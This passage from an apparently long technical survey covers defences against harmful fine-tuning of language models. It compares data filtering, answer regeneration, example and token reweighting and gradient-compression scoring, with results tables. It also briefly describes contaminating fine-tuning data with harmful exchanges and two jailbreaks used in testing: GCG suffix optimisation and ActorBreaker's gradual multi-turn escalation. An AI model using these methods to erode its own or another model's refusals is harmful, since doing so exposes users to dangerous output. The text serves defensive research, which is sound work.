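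| 0.25 | 42.71% / 20.51% | 71.89% / 33.89% |
| 0.5 | 55.58% / 21.28% | 78.54% / 34.20% |
| 0.75 | 64.16% / 20.10% | 82.62% / 33.19% |
| 1 | 74.68% / 19.80% | 86.27% / 33.02% |

Safety and medical ability improved together up to ρ = 0.5. Beyond that, safety kept rising while the health score fell by no more than 1.5 points. On Llama, the mixture changed the safe rate by almost 37 points, far more than switching between selection methods did. Much of that effect presumably comes from the 25,000 clinician-checked replies, which a provider could add without a bilevel method.

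### Regenerating answers instead of dropping them

Removing an example discards its question along with its answer. Yet a harmful question is useful training data if a refusal follows it, and a harmless question with a bad answer needs only a better answer. Xiao and colleagues address this with online self-refining generation, which keeps the question and replaces the answer during training:

1. Choose a set of questions whose answers need replacing, amounting to 5% or 10% of the dataset.
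2. At regular intervals, have the current model write one or more new answers to each of them.
3. Train on the new answers in place of the originals, while continuing to train on the safe data and to update the weight of each question as SEAL does.
4. Multiply the loss on each new answer by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when the model generated it.

An answer that has become 1.5 times as likely since then counts 1.5 times as much. The model also trains on the safe data, so Xiao and colleagues take a rising probability as a sign that the answer agrees with that data. With this ratio, the method doesn't have to solve the bilevel problem again for every new batch of answers.

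They tested this on RedOrca with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either SlimOrca examples or Anthropic's HH data as the safe dataset. The table gives losses on held-out safe data and on the selected RedOrca data (lower is better).

| Method | SlimOrca as safe data: safe / RedOrca | HH as safe data: safe / RedOrca |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.92 / 1.25 | 0.74 / 1.63 |
| Bilevel selection | 0.85 / 1.25 | 0.53 / 1.72 |
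| Regenerating a fixed sample of 10% | 0.83 / 1.20 | 0.47 / 1.45 |
| Regenerating the lowest-ranked 10% | 0.82 / 1.02 | 0.43 / 1.37 |

Regenerating the answers to the lowest-ranked questions worked best in both settings. In a separate experiment on answer quality, regenerating 20% of the data made training unstable. In that experiment, the method took 13.78 hours on Llama with one new answer per question and 30.46 hours with five, compared with 11.75 hours for bilevel selection alone.

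The fall in RedOrca loss is hard to interpret. If the selected data includes the regenerated answers, a lower loss is expected, because a model's own text is easy for it to predict. The loss on held-out safe data doesn't have that problem, and it was lower than with plain bilevel selection by 0.03 with SlimOrca and 0.10 with HH. The method also depends on the current model to write good answers. If fine-tuning has already weakened the model's refusals, it may give a harmful answer to a harmful question and then be trained on that answer. Xiao and colleagues rely on the safe data to prevent this, but their safety experiment measured losses and question-answering accuracy, not how often the model refuses harmful requests.

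## Reducing the training weight of risky examples and tokens

A long programming tutorial may contain one paragraph that erodes safety. A filter has to keep or remove the whole tutorial, and regenerating the answer keeps the question but discards the entire original answer, even if most of it was good. With reweighting, the defender can instead reduce the training weight of the whole example or of individual tokens.

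### The weighted loss

For N training examples with weights w₁ to w_N, the example-level loss is

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. If some weights are 0 and the rest are 1, it is a filter. The loss on one example is an average over the T_i tokens of its response, so the weights can also go inside that average:

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}w_{i,t}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t})\big].$$

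Here π_θ(y_{i,t} | x_i, y_{i,<t}) is the model's probability for token t of the response, given the prompt and the earlier response tokens.

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, and the defender knows that 10 of them are risky. The table shows the total weight that each choice leaves on the useful tokens and on the risky ones.

| Choice | Weight on the 90 useful tokens | Weight on the 10 risky tokens |
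|---|---|---|
| Train as usual | 90 | 10 |
| Remove the example | 0 | 0 |
| Weight the example 0.5 | 45 | 5 |
| Weight the example 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| Weight only the risky tokens 0.1 | 90 | 1 |
| Weight only the risky tokens 0 | 90 | 0 |

Lowering an example's weight reduces the influence of its risky and useful tokens by the same factor, so the ratio of risky to useful training stays at one to nine. Only token weights can change that ratio.

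Reducing the weight of risky tokens, instead of removing whole examples, may preserve only a little more useful data across a whole dataset. If 1,000 out of 10,000 such examples contain ten risky tokens each, removing those examples loses 90,000 of the 990,000 useful tokens, or about 9%. Bach and colleagues discarded four-fifths of their data without losing accuracy, so a user with many similar examples might not notice the loss. Token weights should matter more when the risky examples are hard to replace, such as the longest solutions in a programming dataset.

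A token whose weight is set to 0 also stays in the input, so the model still uses it to predict the tokens that follow. If the ten risky tokens begin a harmful answer and the other 90 finish it, training on those 90 teaches the model how to continue such an answer. Dividing the loss by the 90 remaining tokens instead of the original 100 also raises the weight of each one by 11%, which partly offsets the reduction in training.

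### Weights as safety attributes

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, introduce the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which learns one weight per example during fine-tuning. The defender needs a set of harmful prompts with safe answers but no harmful answers. BDS treats each example's weight as an unknown "safety attribute" and estimates it together with the model's parameters, given the safe data D_safe and the user's data D_ft. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a combination of parameters θ and weight settings ω is

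$$p(\theta,\omega\mid D_{\text{ft}},D_{\text{safe}})\propto p(D_{\text{safe}}\mid\theta)\;p(D_{\text{ft}}\mid\theta,\omega)\;p(D_{\text{ft}}\mid\omega)^{-1}\;p(\theta,\omega).$$

A combination scores well if the model fits the safe answers and also fits the user's examples in proportion to their weights. To turn this into a training procedure, Hu and colleagues set each probability equal to the exponential of a negative loss. They then follow the gradient and add a little random noise at every step, a technique called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Run for long enough, it produces approximate random draws from the distribution. Leaving out the prior p(θ, ω) and the rescaling for batch size, the two updates are

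$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_\theta\Big[\sum_{\text{safe}}\ell(z;\theta)+\sum_i\sigma_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\Big]+\text{noise},$$

$$\omega_i\leftarrow\omega_i-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\sigma_i\Big[\ell(z_i;\theta)-\sum_k\sigma_k\,\ell(z_k;\theta)\Big]+\text{noise},$$

where σ_i is the softmax weight of example i and η is the step size. An example gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if its loss is above it. The model is also learning to refuse harmful prompts, so harmful answers keep a high loss and their weights fall.

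The softmax is essential. If the weights are instead the raw numbers ω_i or a sigmoid of them, the update can only lower a weight. Hu and colleagues found that without the softmax, the weights of harmful and harmless examples fell together, which amounts to discarding the dataset.

BDS updates its weights in the same way as the memory-saving version of SEAL, the bilevel method described earlier, except for the noise and the prior. SEAL uses the weights only to rank examples before a separate fine-tuning run, whereas BDS applies them to the loss throughout training and produces the final model directly. The defender therefore does not have to choose how many examples to remove.

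Hu and colleagues tested BDS on Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 safe examples and 1,000 user examples. They took the user examples from SST2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and replaced a share of them with harmful exchanges from BeaverTails. They measured the ASR on 1,000 BeaverTails test instructions, with a moderation classifier as the judge. The Booster defence hardens the model before fine-tuning by simulating an attack.

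| Contamination rate | Ordinary fine-tuning: ASR / accuracy | Booster: ASR / accuracy | BDS: ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% / 81.5% | 1.9% / 92.9% | 1.1% / 93.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% / 93.1% | 8.3% / 93.2% | 1.2% / 93.7% |
| 20% | 61.7% / 92.9% | 25.5% / 93.4% | 1.3% / 93.7% |
| 50% | not reported | 77.2% / 92.7% | 1.2% / 93.0% |
| 90% | not reported | 75.9% / 91.5% | 1.5% / 92.9% |
| 100% | not reported | 76.6% / – | 1.8% / – |

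With BDS, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 1% at every contamination rate. At 10% contamination, it was between 1.1% and 2.3% on three other tasks and between 0.9% and 1.3% across three models. With only 100 safe examples, the ASR was still low, at 1.7%.

These results probably reflect the training on safe answers more than the weights. Softmax weights add up to 1, so when every example in the dataset is harmful, BDS can lower the weight of one only by raising the weight of others. The low ASR must therefore come largely from the safe data. In that test, Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safe examples instead of 1,000 to make the defence more stable. BDS also learns the safe answers and the user's task together, whereas the ordinary baseline learns them one after the other.

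SST2 is also a favourable test because its one-word sentiment labels look nothing like harmful dialogues. Ordinary fine-tuning on it without contamination left the ASR at 1.3%, so there was no accidental erosion of safety to prevent. A harmless-looking list that weakens refusals might be easy for the model to predict, and its low loss would then give it a higher weight.

Weights learned separately for each example have to be relearned for every new dataset, so Hu and colleagues trained a small network with 125 million parameters to read an example and output its weight. After training on SST2, the network assigned weights to a news classification dataset it was not trained on, and the model fine-tuned with those weights had an ASR of 2.8% and an accuracy of 89.2%. Weights learned directly on the news data gave an ASR of 1.1% and an accuracy of 89.1%.

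In a related approach, *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) first trains the model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. During fine-tuning, it weights the examples within each batch, using what the model learned in safety training to determine which ones to give less weight.

### A safety-trained teacher

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives each of the user's examples a training weight of either 0 or 1, but uses richer targets for the safe data. It first trains a model called Ref-Teacher to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. Ref-Teacher then filters the user's data and guides the training of a separate model, which starts from base weights without any safety training.

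The teacher trains on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals from BeaverTails and 5,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers from Alpaca. The refusal feature R is a refusal direction like the one described earlier, taken at one layer and the prompt's last token. An extra loss term pushes the cosine similarity between R and each prompt's activation towards 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Since R changes as the teacher learns, the method recomputes it at regular intervals.

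During fine-tuning, the weight of a user example with prompt x_i and activation f(x_i) is

$$w_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\cos(R,f(x_i))>\tau\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where τ is a threshold. The model then minimizes

$$L=\frac1{N_{\text{user}}}\sum_i w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i)+\alpha T^2\,\frac1{N_{\text{safety}}}\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}_{\text{teacher},j}\,\Vert\,p^{T}_{\text{model},j}\big).$$

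The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's on the safety data. The teacher's probabilities are soft targets that cover every token in the vocabulary, whereas a written refusal gives only one correct token at each position. The temperature T evens out both sets of probabilities, and α sets the weight of the safety data.

Ham and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 user examples, a mix of GSM8K maths problems and harmful exchanges from BeaverTails. The table gives the ASR and maths accuracy for four training methods. In "Base model with safe data", the model is trained on the user's data and the safety data together, without the teacher or a filter.

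| Contamination rate | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning after a Llama Guard filter | Base model with safe data | Ref-Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% / 41.1% | 1.8% / 43.7% | 0.7% / 46.9% | 0.9% / 48.8% |
| 10% | 16.2% / 39.9% | 1.9% / 42.5% | 1.2% / 47.9% | 1.0% / 49.0% |
| 30% | 57.3% / 39.1% | 1.5% / 41.1% | 3.3% / 46.9% | 0.6% / 45.5% |
| 50% | 71.3% / 37.1% | 1.5% / 38.1% | 7.3% / 44.4% | 0.9% / 44.8% |

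A good example-level filter was enough to keep the ASR below 2% here. The Llama Guard filter had an advantage because Ham and colleagues had fine-tuned it on BeaverTails and Alpaca, which they also used to train the teacher. Most of the gain in maths accuracy came from starting with the base model, and the teacher added only half a percentage point on average (47.0% against 46.5%). Even unweighted training on safe and user data together kept the ASR at 7.3% when half the dataset was harmful, which supports the interpretation of the BDS results above.

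Joint training has a cost. Ham and colleagues compared the gradients from the safety data with those from the user's data, and found that they pointed in opposing directions in 36.8% of cases at 10% contamination. When safety training came first and fine-tuning second, the figure was about 4%. They tested the teacher's two roles separately at the same contamination rate:

| Soft targets | Filter | ASR | Maths accuracy | Conflicting gradients |
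|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.0% | 47.9% | 36.8% |
| Yes | No | 2.2% | 46.2% | 34.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.6% | 46.5% | 36.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5% | 49.0% | 29.6% |

The filter improved safety but reduced accuracy somewhat. Ham and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset and a greater risk of overfitting. Soft targets helped only when used with the filter. The differences in accuracy are small, and standard deviations in the other experiments on this dataset were often half a point or more.

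The safe data mattered most when the user's harmless examples were general instructions with answers from AlpacaEval, again with 10% contamination. Ordinary fine-tuning after the Llama Guard filter reached an ASR of 46.5%, compared with less than 1% on sentiment and news classification, so removing the openly harmful examples was evidently not enough to protect the model from the ordinary ones. Adding safety instructions to the filtered data lowered the ASR to 4.9%, and Ref-Teacher lowered it to 2.4%.

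### Comparing two models token by token

To weight individual tokens, a defender needs a risk score for each one. A defender can get these scores by comparing a model that has lost its safety training with one that has not. If the unsafe model assigns a token a much higher probability than the safe model does, the token probably belongs to behaviour that safety training suppresses.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, published at ICLR, base their method TOSS on this idea. It compares the loss of a safety-degraded model with that of a model oriented towards the user's task. Written so that a high value means high risk, the score of a token y_t is

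$$s_t=\log\pi_{\text{degraded}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{task}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the degraded model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the task-oriented model gives it 0.05, the score is log 10, or 2.3. The score is close to 0 for a technical term that both models give a high probability. Comparing with a task-oriented model presumably keeps the vocabulary of the user's subject from being removed, since a general safety-trained model might give those words low probabilities. TOSS then removes the unsafe tokens from training and keeps the rest of the response.

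The score's accuracy depends on the degraded model, so a refinement called TOSS-Pro uses several rounds to improve that model's ability to identify unsafe tokens. The paper reports better safety and task performance than example-level defences.

Dual-Reference SFT, or DR-SFT, uses a similar contrast but turns it into a sliding weight. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, designed it for examples that contain harmful and harmless content side by side. The method adapts DPO, the preference-training method mentioned earlier, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A fine-tuning dataset has only one answer per prompt, so DR-SFT uses two fixed reference models in place of the pair:

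- The positive reference, π_p, is the original safety-trained model.
- The negative reference, π_n, is the same model after one pass of fine-tuning on 2,500 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF.

For each token, two rewards measure how much more likely the model in training, π_θ, finds it than each reference does: r_p = log(π_θ/π_p) and r_n = log(π_θ/π_n). The loss is

$$L=-\sum_t\frac1\beta\log S\big(\beta(r_p-c_t\,r_n)\big),\qquad c_t=1-4\min\!\big(S(\log\pi_p-\log\pi_n),\,0.5\big),$$

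where S is the sigmoid function, S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β sets the strength of the constraint. The control value c_t is −1 for a token that the safety-trained model finds at least as likely as the unsafe one does, and approaches 1 for a token that only the unsafe model expects.

The formula looks complicated, but its effect is simple. Its gradient for a token equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

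$$w_t=S\big(\beta(c_t r_n-r_p)\big)\,(1-c_t).$$

An and colleagues set β to 0.001, so the sigmoid factor stays very close to 0.5 unless the probabilities differ enormously. Substituting c_t then gives approximately

$$w_t\approx\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{2\pi_p}{\pi_p+\pi_n}\Big).$$

| Token (invented values) | π_p | π_n | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in a maths solution | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Common word midway through a harmful answer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
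| Opening word of a harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

At this setting, DR-SFT is almost exactly a token-weighted loss whose weights are fixed before training starts. The weights never become negative, so the method withholds training on risky tokens but does not push the model away from them. The preference-style component adds little. Raising β a hundredfold, to 0.1, lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR on BeaverTails only from 14.3% to 13.4%, and also lowered its maths score from 38.5% to 36.5%.

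An and colleagues also found that the suppression mostly affects the early tokens of a harmful answer. This fits the earlier evidence that refusals depend on the opening words, but it also means the model still trains on much of the later harmful text.

### Results for DR-SFT

The main comparison is with Constrained SFT, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Constrained SFT also weights tokens, but it uses only a safety-trained reference and keeps the first five tokens of every response close to it, regardless of their content. After training on 100 explicitly harmful examples, DR-SFT had an ASR of 2.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3.9% on Gemma-3-4B-IT and 1.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Constrained SFT had ASRs of 25.2%, 10.1% and 21.5%, respectively, and ordinary fine-tuning had ASRs between 87.8% and 95.1%.

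Those runs had no useful task data to preserve, so Samsum, a harmless dataset of dialogues with summaries, is a fairer test of the trade-off. The score in the table is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning: ASR / score | Constrained SFT: ASR / score | DR-SFT: ASR / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.1% / 51.6 | 20.0% / 50.1 | 2.1% / 50.4 |
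| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 24.8% / 50.7 | 15.8% / 49.4 | 13.6% / 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.5% / 52.4 | 15.4% / 51.3 | 14.2% / 49.4 |

On Llama 2, DR-SFT clearly improved the trade-off. On the two newer models, it was only one or two points safer than Constrained SFT and scored almost two points lower on the task.

Token weights should help most with examples that combine a maths problem and a harmful request, because removing the whole example would lose the maths. After training on such data, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 1.3% with DR-SFT, 20.3% with Constrained SFT and 42.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. The corresponding rates were 33.3%, 51.8% and 81.2% for Qwen2.5, and 42.0%, 51.8% and 91.5% for Gemma 3, so the newer models still learned much of the harmful behaviour even with DR-SFT. In all three models, maths scores with DR-SFT were within 2.5 points of those with ordinary fine-tuning.

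The baselines might have done better with different settings. Constrained SFT's ASR on Llama 2 fell from 25.2% to 6.1% when the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps, while DR-SFT stayed at 2.1%. An and colleagues left this warm-up out of most experiments to approximate the worst case, but a provider that runs the fine-tuning controls the learning rate and could use a warm-up.

### Scoring partial responses with a guardrail

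A token's risk can also be estimated with a model that detects harmful text. *Shape it Up!* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced STAR-DSS, which scores partial responses with a guardrail model (a moderation classifier). These scores rise where the text turns harmful, whereas a single verdict on the complete response doesn't show where the harm is and can be skewed by a reassuring first or last sentence. An and colleagues group STAR-DSS with methods that keep the fine-tuned model close to a safe reference.

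Using a guardrail doesn't require a safety-degraded model, and developers can replace the guardrail when a better one appears. But it probably has the same blind spot as moderation classifiers used as filters, so harmless-looking tokens would keep their full weight even if training on them eroded safety. The first few tokens of a compliant answer matter most for refusals, but an opening like "Here are five ways" is not harmful in itself, so a guardrail has to infer the risk from the prompt.

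### Does finer weighting give a better trade-off?

The 100-token example favours token weights only if the scores are accurate and the extra tokens they keep are useful for training. The experiments do not isolate this benefit well. TOSS reportedly beats example-level defences. An and colleagues compare DR-SFT with ordinary fine-tuning, Constrained SFT and Lisa, which alternates between training on safe data and on the user's data, so none of their baselines removes whole examples. Hu and colleagues report that BDS beat the activation filter SAFT on safety and accuracy, and they credit its soft weights, which avoid the errors of a hard cut-off. But BDS also trains on safe answers, while SAFT only removes examples, so the weights may not account for the whole improvement.

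The methods also differ in how much they train the model. Reducing weights is a way of training less, which protects safety by itself, as the earlier results with lower learning rates and random selection showed. In BDS, the softmax keeps the total weight on the user's data constant, so the method shifts training from some examples to others without reducing it. DR-SFT doesn't keep the total constant, so lowering a token's weight to 0.2 reduces the overall amount of training. DR-SFT's lower Samsum scores could partly reflect this.

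One of DR-SFT's ablations also suggests this. An alternative control function based on the hyperbolic tangent gives a token a weight of about 0.88 instead of 1 when both references assign it equal probability. It lowered the ASR on BeaverTails from 14.3% to 13.4%, but An and colleagues rejected it because the model learned noticeably less maths. A better control experiment, which their ablations do not include, would shuffle each response's weights among its tokens, so that the total stays the same and only the assignment of weights to tokens changes.

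### When the scoring model is wrong

Suppose a token scorer finds 8 of the 10 risky tokens in the 100-token response and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 useful ones. Giving the flagged tokens a weight of 0 leaves 81 useful and 2 risky tokens. A weight of 0.2 leaves the equivalent of 82.8 useful and 3.6 risky tokens. Soft weights recover some of the useful training lost to false alarms, but also let through some of the harm the scorer found. Neither weight reduces the influence of the two risky tokens the scorer missed.

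Ref-Teacher shows how a scorer can fail on new kinds of text. It caught at least 99.9% of the harmful prompts and kept 97.7% of the harmless GSM8K problems, but it kept only 77.0% of the harmless AlpacaEval prompts, so a user with a general instruction dataset would lose almost a quarter of it. The resulting model still had the best AlpacaEval score of all the methods, 72.1% against 64.4% for the version with no teacher or filter. Because the score depends only on the prompt, Ref-Teacher, like GradSafe, also discards examples in which the response refuses a harmful request.

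DR-SFT fails when its two references are too similar. Training the negative reference on 1,000 unsafe examples instead of 2,500 hardly changed the ASR on BeaverTails (14.5% versus 14.3%), but with 250 examples it rose to 19.8%. If the two references were identical, every c_t would be −1 and the loss would reduce to a form of Constrained SFT, which with β at 0.001 is practically ordinary fine-tuning. An and colleagues warn that this can happen for kinds of harm missing from the negative reference's training data. The failure would go unnoticed, because the weights would look just like those of a harmless dataset.

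BDS scores each example by the loss of the model being trained rather than with a fixed scorer, so its mistakes can reinforce themselves. A harmless but unusual example starts with a high loss, so BDS lowers its weight. The model then learns less from it, and its loss stays high. That example may be the one the user most wants the model to learn. Hu and colleagues prove a related result for the version without the softmax, where errors made early in training have the greatest influence on the final weights.

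## Compute cost and cheaper approximations

A defender has to compute a score for every training example, and gradient scores require the most compute. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB per example. Storing the gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning mixture, would need about 13 petabytes.

A filter does not always need to store the gradients. The two-sided gradient score compares every example with the same reference vector, so the defender can compute an example's gradient, take one dot product and discard the gradient. But if the references change, the defender has to compute all the gradients again, which takes about as much compute as one pass of training over the dataset, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Six gradients would also more than fill the memory of an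 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPU, so the defender can process only a few examples at a time.

LoRA reduces the storage that gradients require. Shen and colleagues trained 6.9 million LoRA parameters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the gradient for one example takes about 14 MB, and a million examples take about 14 TB.

### Random projection

Random projection shortens a gradient g with n numbers to k numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix P with k rows and n columns. If the entries of P are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/k, then for any two gradients a and b

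$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Pa)\cdot(Pb)\big]=a^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[P^{\top}P]\,b=a\cdot b.$$

The last step holds because the expected value of PᵀP is the identity matrix. Products of two different random entries average to zero, and each diagonal position adds up k squares that average 1/k. Any single projection misses the true value by some amount. With normally distributed entries, the standard deviation of the error is

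$$\sqrt{\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert b\rVert^2+(a\cdot b)^2}{k}}.$$

For gradients of length 1 that are nearly at right angles, projecting to k numbers typically changes their similarity by about 1/√k, or 0.016 when k is 4,096. Safety scores depend on differences not much larger than that. He and colleagues measured cosine similarities for lists that were only 0.09 above those for random examples and 0.04 above those for maths problems. With 4,096 numbers, the scores would usually distinguish lists from random examples, but often not from maths problems. With 256 numbers, the error would be 0.06, larger than the gap between lists and maths problems.

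The random matrix is too large to use directly. For an 8-billion-parameter model and an output of 4,096 numbers, Choe and colleagues put its size at 128 terabytes, and multiplying by it usually takes more compute than the backward pass that produced the gradient.

### Projecting each layer from two sides

LoGRA, the method that Choe and colleagues propose, never builds the full gradient. Instead, it takes the error signal δ_t and the input activation x_t that make up a weight matrix's gradient at each token, shortens them separately with small random matrices P_out and P_in, and then multiplies them:

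$$M(z)=P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,G(z)\,P_{\text{in}}=\sum_t\big(P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\delta_t\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}^{\top}x_t\big)^{\top}.$$

The largest weight matrices in the open model OLMo-3-7B are 11,008 by 4,096, or about 45 million entries. Shortening each side to 32 numbers gives an M with 1,024 entries and requires two random matrices with about 483,000 entries in total. An ordinary projection to 1,024 numbers would need a random matrix with 46 billion entries.

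Dot products are still correct on average, but the error can be larger than with an ordinary projection of the same size. Suppose two tokens have nearly identical activations and unrelated error signals. Only the 32 numbers on the error side distinguish them, so the error in their dot product is about 1/√32, or 0.18, compared with 1/√1,024, or 0.03, for an ordinary projection. Summing over many tokens and layers should average out some of this error.

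Choe and colleagues tested LoGRA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one A100 GPU. The stored gradients for a billion tokens of text took up 3.5 terabytes, and the system could then compare 79,004 pairs of training and test examples per second. EK-FAC, an older method that recomputes the training gradients for each batch of test examples, compared 12.2 pairs per second. In experiments that retrained small models on subsets of their data, LoGRA predicted the effects of the retraining slightly less accurately than EK-FAC.

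### Storing two vectors per layer

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the small matrix M further by approximating it as the outer product of two vectors, M ≈ uvᵀ. This takes 32 + 32 = 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The dot product of two compressed gradients is then (u_a·u_b)(v_a·v_b), summed over layers, which can be computed without rebuilding the matrices.

The table shows the storage for Tulu 3 and a 7-billion-parameter model, assuming 32 blocks, seven weight matrices per block, and two bytes per number. A block is one of the repeated groups of layers that make up the model.

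| What the filter stores | Per example | All 939,343 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 14 GB | 13 PB |
| 32 × 32 projection of every layer | 459 KB | 431 GB |
| Two vectors of 32 numbers for every layer | 29 KB | 27 GB |
| The same, last four blocks only | 3.6 KB | 3.4 GB |

Keeping only two vectors loses a lot of information. In OLMo-3-7B, the two vectors retained 39% of the squared size of the projected gradient in the attention layers and 31% in the feed-forward layers. Li, Le and colleagues accept this because the saved space allows a larger projection. They scored each method by training for one step on the examples it retrieved and measuring how much more likely the target answer became. LoGRA scored 0.546% and used 1,639 GiB. With the same projection, LoRIF scored 0.495% and used 81 GiB. With a projection eight times larger on each side, LoRIF scored 0.986% and used only 647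 GiB.

Compressing gradients does little to shorten the time needed to compute them. Computing them for 2.2 million examples with OLMo-3-7B took 67 to 70 hours on one Nvidia H200 for either method and any projection size, even with every example cut to 1,024 tokens.

### Gradients from the last four blocks

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues introduced SimpleLoRIF, which simplifies LoRIF in two ways. First, it drops the correction for curvature. LoRIF's score is g_te·H⁻¹g_tr, where g_te and g_tr are the test and training gradients and H is a matrix of second derivatives like the one in the bilevel methods. SimpleLoRIF uses the dot product g_te·g_tr because filtering only requires ranking examples, not estimating each one's exact effect.

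That argument is incomplete, since H changes the order of the examples as well as the scale of the scores. On GPT-2 small, plain dot products of projected gradients correlated with retraining results at only 0.06, compared with 0.31 for LoGRA, which includes the correction and uses the same storage. On OLMo-3-7B the gap was smaller, 0.411% against 0.546% on the one-step test. Li, Le and colleagues did not scale those dot products by gradient length, which may explain part of the gap.

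The second simplification shortens the backward pass. This pass runs from the model's output back towards its input, so a filter that uses gradients from only the last four blocks can stop after those blocks. If a full backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, spread evenly over 32 blocks, scoring an example takes the compute of 1 + 2 × 4/32 = 1.25 forward passes instead of 3. An activation score that runs the whole model takes 1, and three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning take 9. Scoring would therefore add about 33% to the compute of such a run with full gradients, 14% with four blocks and 11% with activations.

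Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well gradients predicted learning on a maths benchmark. They did the following:

1. They computed a compressed gradient for every training and test problem, counting the loss on the answer only.
2. They scored each test problem by its cosine similarity to the nearest training problem.
3. They measured how well this score predicted which test problems the model newly solved after training.

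Using four blocks gave an AUROC of 0.684 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.65 for two blocks. Six or eight blocks did little better than four. Changing the projection size made little difference. Reading fewer tokens of each example saved time, but the researchers doubted it would work for long documents. They report a 91.53% speedup from using four blocks, which probably means scoring ran almost twice as fast. Even with no backward pass, the forward pass would still take a third of the original compute.

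The result may not carry over to safety. The maths test measures which problems a model learns to solve from similar ones, whereas a safety filter has to find examples that weaken refusals despite having nothing in common with a harmful request. LARF and DataShield, the activation filters described earlier, found the clearest safety signal in Llama 3 around layer 13 or 14 of 32, well before the last four blocks. However, Bach and colleagues found a weak link between large gradients and lost safety training in the final layer and none in the middle layers. Choe and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a subset of layers does not capture an example's full influence. Comparing models fine-tuned on data filtered using all the blocks with models fine-tuned on data filtered using only the last four would settle the question, but Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned models to test only the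 four-block safety filter.

### SafeTulu

To build SafeTulu, Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3 with SimpleLoRIF. The scoring model was Qwen3-0.6B, far smaller than most of the models that people fine-tune. Computing compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples took 1 hour and 1 minute on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The harmful references were 43,469 unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, which the researchers grouped into clusters. The score of a training example x against a cluster c is its average similarity to the members of that cluster:

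$$\mathrm{score}(x,c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t\in c}\sum_{\ell}\big(u_\ell^{x}\cdot u_\ell^{t}\big)\big(v_\ell^{x}\cdot v_\ell^{t}\big).$$

They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores, about 188,000, and fine-tuned several models on the rest.

Their safety tests used two jailbreaks instead of plain harmful requests. The first, GCG, uses the model's weights to optimize a suffix for each harmful request, starting from 20 exclamation marks and taking 500 steps. The second, ActorBreaker, is a conversation that begins with innocent questions about people or organizations connected to the harmful topic and gradually moves towards it. The table gives the ASR for GCG and then for ActorBreaker, averaged over three training runs. All the filters removed 20% of the data.

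| Fine-tuned model | Unfiltered | Random removal | LLM judge | He and colleagues' score | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% / 43.0% | 52.0% / 41.7% | 47.3% / 39.7% | 46.3% / 42.0% | 37.0% / 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% / 42.7% | 40.0% / 43.3% | 39.0% / 41.7% | 35.3% / 43.3% | 30.3% / 39.7% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48.3% / 47.0% | 48.0% / 46.0% | 46.3% / 45.7% | 49.0% / 46.7% | 41.3% / 43.3% |
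| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% / 41.7% | 9.7% / 43.7% | 8.7% / 43.3% | 9.3% / 41.3% | 7.0% / 37.7% |

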